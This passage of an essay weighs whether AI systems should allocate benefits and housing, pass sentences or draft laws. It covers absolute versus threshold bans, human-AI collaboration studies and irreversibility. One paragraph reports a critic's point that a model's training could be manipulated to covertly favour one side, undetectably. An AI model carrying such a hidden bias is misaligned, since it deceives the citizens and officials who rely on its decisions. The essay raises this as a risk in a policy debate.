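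Benefits matter far more to the people who receive them. The Federation of American Scientists' *How State Leaders Can Put People First in AI Decision-Making* (2026) estimates that AI systems make decisions that can affect tens of millions of low-income Americans, and urges states to ask whether to use AI before asking how. The answer could differ between decisions in the same benefits office. A claimant who quickly receives what she is owed has little reason to mind that no human considered her case. The objections concern refusals and situations the rules don't cover, such as that of the woman who missed her appointment to sit with a dying neighbour. A machine could approve claims by itself and pass the rest to an official with the time and authority to disagree with it.

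Nearly every objection applies to sentencing. A sentence takes away a basic liberty and expresses blame, and compensation cannot restore years wrongly spent in prison. But the objections apply most clearly to passing sentence, and would still allow a judge to use an AI to look up the sentences others received for similar crimes or to check whether she has been harsher before lunch. A defendant may also be able to give up his claim to a human judge, so an exclusion could let him choose to be sentenced by an AI.

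Legislation is different because a law on fuel duty, for example, does not judge anyone in particular. The main objection to AI legislating is that the people bound by a law should be its authors, and no citizen can waive that on behalf of the others. An AI could still draft bills, estimate their costs and find contradictory clauses, but people would have to choose which bills to consider, debate them and vote on them. European law does the least to address this objection. Article 22 of the GDPR concerns decisions about individuals, and the AI Act does not list drafting laws among its high-risk uses, so a parliament could pass whatever an AI wrote, without reading it, and violate neither.

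## From objection to prohibition: how much weight the moral reasons carry

A sound objection to letting a machine decide something does not by itself show that a society should forbid it. A ban on rule by AI could be absolute, it could lapse once keeping the machine out did terrible enough harm, or it could rest on a reason that people weigh against others case by case. The choice among these matters more the better the machine is at governing.

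### Thirty lives a year

In an invented example, a country has too few emergency flats, and its officials decide who gets one. Every year 120 people on the waiting list die avoidable deaths. If an AI made the decisions alone, using criteria set by the legislature, there would be 90 such deaths.

The difference of thirty is a net figure. The AI might save fifty people the officials would have turned away, and turn away twenty the officials would have saved. Those twenty may seem to have a special complaint, as if the country had sacrificed them for the others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontological Ethics* (2007) describes two standard cases that help test whether they do. In one, a runaway trolley will kill five workers unless someone switches it to a siding, where it will kill one. Most people think switching it is permissible. In the other, a surgeon could save five patients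 by killing a healthy man for his organs, which almost everyone condemns. One explanation is that the surgeon would be using the man, whereas switching the trolley would save the five workers even if the siding were empty.

The housing case is like the siding, because the fifty would get their flats even if the twenty had never applied. An applicant who doesn't know which group she would be in is also more likely to survive with the AI. So the case for keeping the officials has to rest on something other than the objection that the AI sacrifices some applicants for others, such as her claim to reasons she can understand or to a hearing from another person.

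### A ban without exceptions

Philosophers call a moral rule a constraint if it forbids an act even when the act would have better results. An absolute constraint holds however bad the results of obeying it are. Kant endorsed the saying "do justice though the world perish". Under an absolute ban on machines making such decisions, the officials would keep their job if the AI could save thirty lives a year, and also if it could save 300 or 3,000. (For gaps that large, imagine a much bigger country in a much colder winter.)

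Perhaps the most common and forceful criticism of absolute constraints, according to Cook (2017), is that they require people to let preventable catastrophes happen. A defender can accept this, and might add that causing harm is worse than failing to prevent it. That defence is more plausible for a ban on torture than for a ban on letting AI allocate housing. Torture does something terrible to its victim, while an AI that offers a woman a flat does nothing comparable to her. The government also decides who gets the flats, so it is hard to argue that it merely fails to prevent the deaths.

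An absolute ban looks more plausible for a legislature, where self-government is at stake, but even there it could cause a greater loss of self-government than it prevents. Suppose army officers are about to seize power permanently, and people can stop them only by letting an AI govern for a year. The ban would require people to accept permanent military rule. Philosophers call this the paradox of deontology: a constraint can forbid someone to commit a wrong even when doing so would prevent more wrongs of the same kind.

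The ban would also need a precise boundary, but rule by AI is a matter of degree. If officials follow the AI's advice in 95 cases out of 100, it is unclear whether they or the AI are allocating the flats. The SCHUFA case raised the same difficulty. Someone who would let 3,000 people die rather than break the ban should be able to say exactly what it forbids. They should also be able to say how sure they must be that an arrangement breaks it, since forbidding every arrangement that might break it would rule out most AI advice.

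### A ban that ends at a threshold

Under threshold deontology, a moral constraint applies until the consequences of obeying it become bad enough. If the threshold were 1,000 lives a year, human officials would keep their jobs if replacing them with AI would save 30 or 300 lives a year, but not if it would save 3,000.

The standard difficulty is explaining why the threshold is 1,000 and not 900 or 2,000. Any fixed number also has odd effects just below it. The philosopher Larry Alexander points out that someone one life short of the threshold might be allowed to endanger one more person, so that breaking the constraint to save everyone becomes permissible. Similarly, a minister who wanted the AI, and whose officials were causing 999 deaths a year, could make the change permissible by letting the officials' work get slightly worse.

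In government, it is also unclear over what period the lives should be counted. Thirty lives a year is 1,020 over thirty-four years. Someone who counts year by year would keep the officials indefinitely, while someone who counts over a generation would replace them now. The usual examples of threshold deontology, such as a hidden bomb, don't raise this problem because they happen once, whereas a housing office makes the same kind of decision every week.

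In another version, the threshold rises with the seriousness of the wrong, so it would take much less to justify stepping on a snail than on a baby. This version fits the debate over rule by AI because the moral objections are much stronger for some decisions than for others. The threshold might be 100 lives a year for emergency housing and far higher for criminal sentencing. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the more closely the threshold follows the seriousness of the wrong, the harder it is to distinguish this view from simply weighing the wrong against the good.

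### One reason among others

If the objections are pro tanto reasons, no line separates permissible cases from impermissible ones, and people have to use their judgment. They have no agreed way to compare thirty lives with the loss of a human decision. The objections may also stop making any difference, since a large enough benefit can always outweigh them.

Even when a government overrides the moral reasons against rule by AI, those reasons can still affect what it owes people. A country that put an AI in charge of housing might owe rejected applicants an explanation they could follow and a person to complain to. An instrumentalist would provide these only if they improved the results.

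Other choices suggest roughly how people weigh self-government against lives. Suppose holding a general election in winter would spread flu and cause thirty extra deaths. Few people would call it off, though many would postpone it until spring to save 3,000 lives. So they seem to value self-government more than thirty lives but do not treat every part of it as absolute. Allocating flats matters much less to self-government than an election does, provided the legislature sets the criteria and can take the job back. With those safeguards, saving thirty lives a year seems enough to justify letting the AI allocate flats, but not replacing the legislature.

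The table shows who would allocate the flats under each kind of ban, using the invented thresholds.

| Form of exclusion | AI saves 30 a year | AI saves 300 a year | AI saves 3,000 a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute | Officials | Officials | Officials |
| Fixed threshold of 1,000 lives | Officials | Officials | AI |
| Threshold of 100 lives for housing | Officials | AI | AI |
| One reason among others | AI, with safeguards | AI, with safeguards | AI, with safeguards |

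### The price of a human decision

The table compares officials working alone with an AI working alone. If the officials took the AI's advice and deaths fell from 120 to 92 a year, requiring a human decision would lead to two more deaths a year than letting the AI decide, rather than thirty more. The harm done by barring AI from governing therefore depends on how much of the benefit remains when people have the final say.

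People who work with an AI that is better than they are tend to make its decisions worse. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) estimated by how much, using 370 results published between 2020 and 2023 and measuring differences in standard deviations so that results from different tasks could be compared. When the AI alone was better than people alone, the combination did worse than the AI by 0.54 standard deviations. Overall, people working with AI did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than the better of the two alone by 0.23.

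In one experiment on spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55 per cent of the time, the AI alone 73 per cent, and people who saw the AI's answers 69 per cent. With photographs of birds, people alone scored 81 per cent, the AI alone 73 per cent, and the two together 90 per cent. The researchers suggest that people who are better at a task than the AI are also better at knowing when to ignore it.

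If the housing officials gained as much from advice as people did with the hotel reviews, insisting on a human decision would lose about 7 of the 30 lives, 67 of the 300 or 667 of the 3,000. All three figures are below the threshold of 1,000, so the officials would keep the final say. But that experiment may overstate how much advice helps. Across all the experiments in which the AI was better, advice improved people's performance by 0.74 and left them 0.54 short of the AI. Very roughly, that is less than three-fifths of the possible gain. At that rate, nearly 1,300 of the 3,000 lives would be lost, and the officials would no longer have the final say.

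Most of those experiments used AI from before the age of chatbots. In October 2026 the same researchers published an update on generative AI in *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), using AI agents to find and analyse the studies. It covers 1,955 results from 420 papers. The pattern was the same, although hardly any of the studies had been in the earlier analysis. AI improved people's performance by 0.53, but in the 171 results that allowed the comparison, people and AI together did 0.35 worse than the better of the two alone. Combinations did better when people and AI handled different parts of a task, which is encouraging for arrangements where people set the criteria and machines apply them.

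Some of the loss may be avoidable. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined the 74 papers behind the 2024 analysis. Only ten included conditions in which participants found out whether they had been right. When people received both this feedback and the AI's explanations, the combination tended to do better than either people or AI alone, though the estimate was uncertain. With explanations but no feedback, the combination did clearly worse than the better of the two. Housing officials could struggle to get feedback, since they would rarely learn whether someone they had housed would otherwise have died.

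Doctors are having a similar argument. In August 2026 an essay in the medical journal JAMA by Ezekiel Emanuel and others argued that supervision by doctors may sometimes make AI less accurate. The essay cites a study in which GPT-4 alone had a median score of 92 per cent for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 76 per cent for doctors using it, according to epocrates' *Will AI alone best physician-AI collaboration?* (2026). Nearly all the evidence comes from written or simulated cases, and two of the four authors have commercial interests in autonomous care. In Axios' *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (2026), John Whyte, the head of the American Medical Association, gave a different kind of reason for keeping doctors involved: "We're talking about the delivery of health care to people."

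Another way of combining people and AI, pooling their separate judgments, does better. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes a study of over 40,000 diagnoses in which mixed groups were more accurate than either people or AI systems alone, because people and AI made different mistakes. But pooling gives no person the final say. A formula that counted an official's opinion alongside the outputs of five machines might produce excellent decisions without satisfying someone who thinks a human being should make them.

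The evidence from courts is less encouraging. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* reports a randomised trial in which seeing a risk score did not make judges' bail decisions more accurate. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) note in *Man and Machine* that the judges followed the score about 70 per cent of the time. The score was less accurate than the judges, though, so the trial is weak evidence about advice from a better machine. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang found that 90 per cent of the judges they studied did worse than an algorithm when they overrode it in bail decisions, and most chose no better than at random. The other 10 per cent were more accurate and fairer than the algorithm, apparently because they made better use of information it lacked. A court could let only those judges override the algorithm, but defendants before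 the other judges would then get the machine's decision.

Officials can avoid the loss by always agreeing with the better machine, and they may drift into doing so anyway. In Wharton's *Why Adding a Human Doesn’t Automatically Make AI Better*, the researcher Cachon argues that careful checking becomes more expensive to motivate as AI improves, because checkers so rarely find a mistake.

Whether a human decision of that kind is worth keeping depends on which objection it is meant to answer. A legislature that could reject an AI's budget but almost never does still has the power to reject it, which matters to the objections about self-government and domination. But a judge who signs every sentence without reading it does not bear its moral weight in Susienka's sense. Keeping the power to refuse a machine's decisions can therefore have little effect on their quality, while requiring real human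 judgment in every case may make decisions much worse if the machine is much better at them.

### Compared with a corrupt government

The officials in the housing example are honest but make mistakes. If they instead served a ruling general and sold the flats, or left the general's opponents to freeze, people would have no self-government for an AI to take away. Being refused a flat by a machine would also be hardly more degrading than being refused one for not paying a bribe. Many of the moral objections would apply to both governments, so they would give little reason to prefer the human one. The number of lives saved would then matter more, and an absolute ban on AI rule would protect the general.

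Corruption is also a worry in democracies. Across the OECD, a group of 38 mostly rich countries, Gallup found that a median of 59 per cent of people said in 2025 that corruption was widespread in their government. The survey measures what people believe, which may differ from how much corruption there is.

*A Case for Superhuman Governance, using AI*, a post on an effective altruism forum, argues that AI could make organisations far more honest than people have managed to. It proposes systems that would watch politicians and executives for misconduct, and a requirement that both a person and an AI authorise sensitive actions. Few leaders would agree to constant surveillance, but developers could design an AI to accept it. The post imagines institutions that are "99.99" per cent reliable in avoiding corruption and lies.

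That figure is an aspiration, and the post gives no evidence that any system has achieved it. Despite its title, the post does not propose rule by AI. In the discussion below it, the author denies wanting to replace top leaders with machines soon and recommends "augmenting" existing institutions. Much of the hoped-for benefit is therefore compatible with keeping AI out of final decisions.

One critic replied that AI would make corruption easier to hide. Someone could manipulate a model's training so that it slightly favoured one side, and nobody could find the bias by reading its code. Human decisions are spread over many people, which limits the damage any one person can do. Another critic, like Livermore, feared losing the friction that bureaucrats provide. The author answered that humans are often opaque too, and that instead of making the decisions directly, AI could write dependable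 software for key tasks, and people could inspect that software.

The first criticism is especially serious under a brutal government. The general would choose the AI, and he might use it to find his opponents faster. The AI would be an improvement only if someone else controlled it, perhaps after a peace agreement that both sides trusted it to carry out. But if people could take power from the general, they might also be able to hold elections. Even if an AI would be better than the worst government, that is little reason to prefer it to the best one available. It is a stronger reason to use an AI temporarily, for example to hand out food and housing until the country can hold a vote.

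### When a mistake cannot be undone

So far the competence assumption has been treated as certain, but no real country could be sure of it. Suppose the housing AI has done well in tests. There is a four in five chance that it would bring the number of deaths down to 90 a year, and a one in five chance that it would fail in ways the tests missed and cause 300. On average, that would be:

0.8 × 90 + 0.2 × 300 = 132 deaths a year

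This is worse than the officials' 120. Over ten years, the expected total would be 1,320 deaths if the country put the AI in charge permanently, and 1,200 if it kept the officials. But the country could also try the AI for a year, see which kind it was, and bring the officials back if it had failed. The expected total would then be:

0.8 × 900 + 0.2 × (300 + 9 × 120) = 996 deaths

The same uncertain machine is therefore worth trying only if the country can reverse its decision. This argument supports revocable mandates without relying on a right to self-government. It also assumes that a year's results would show whether the machine was good. The difference between 90 deaths and 300 would be obvious, but Rost doubts that people could judge a ruler far more capable than themselves by its results. If Rost is right, they would learn much less from a trial.

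This is a strong reason for caution, but it is no longer purely moral, because it depends on the chance that the machine will fail. If the country knew that the AI would always do better, the calculation would favour putting it in charge permanently. The same reasoning would apply to a human agency that nobody could dismiss and whose methods nobody had tested. Ethics still matters in deciding how much risk to impose on the people waiting for housing. By contrast, Mill's argument against allowing people to sell themselves into slavery would count against a permanent handover even to a machine certain to govern well.

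Keeping people in charge can also do irreversible harm. If the AI really is better, thirty people die every year that the country waits. In an essay from Forethought, the author argues that we should expect AI to make much better decisions than people on a range of important subjects, and worries about machines locking in the moral beliefs of people alive today. The author therefore favours AI that can revise its moral judgments. This would make lock-in less likely, but people would be less sure what the AI would come to value. A permanent ban on rule by AI could also lock in today's judgment, because a later generation with better evidence might be unable to repeal it.
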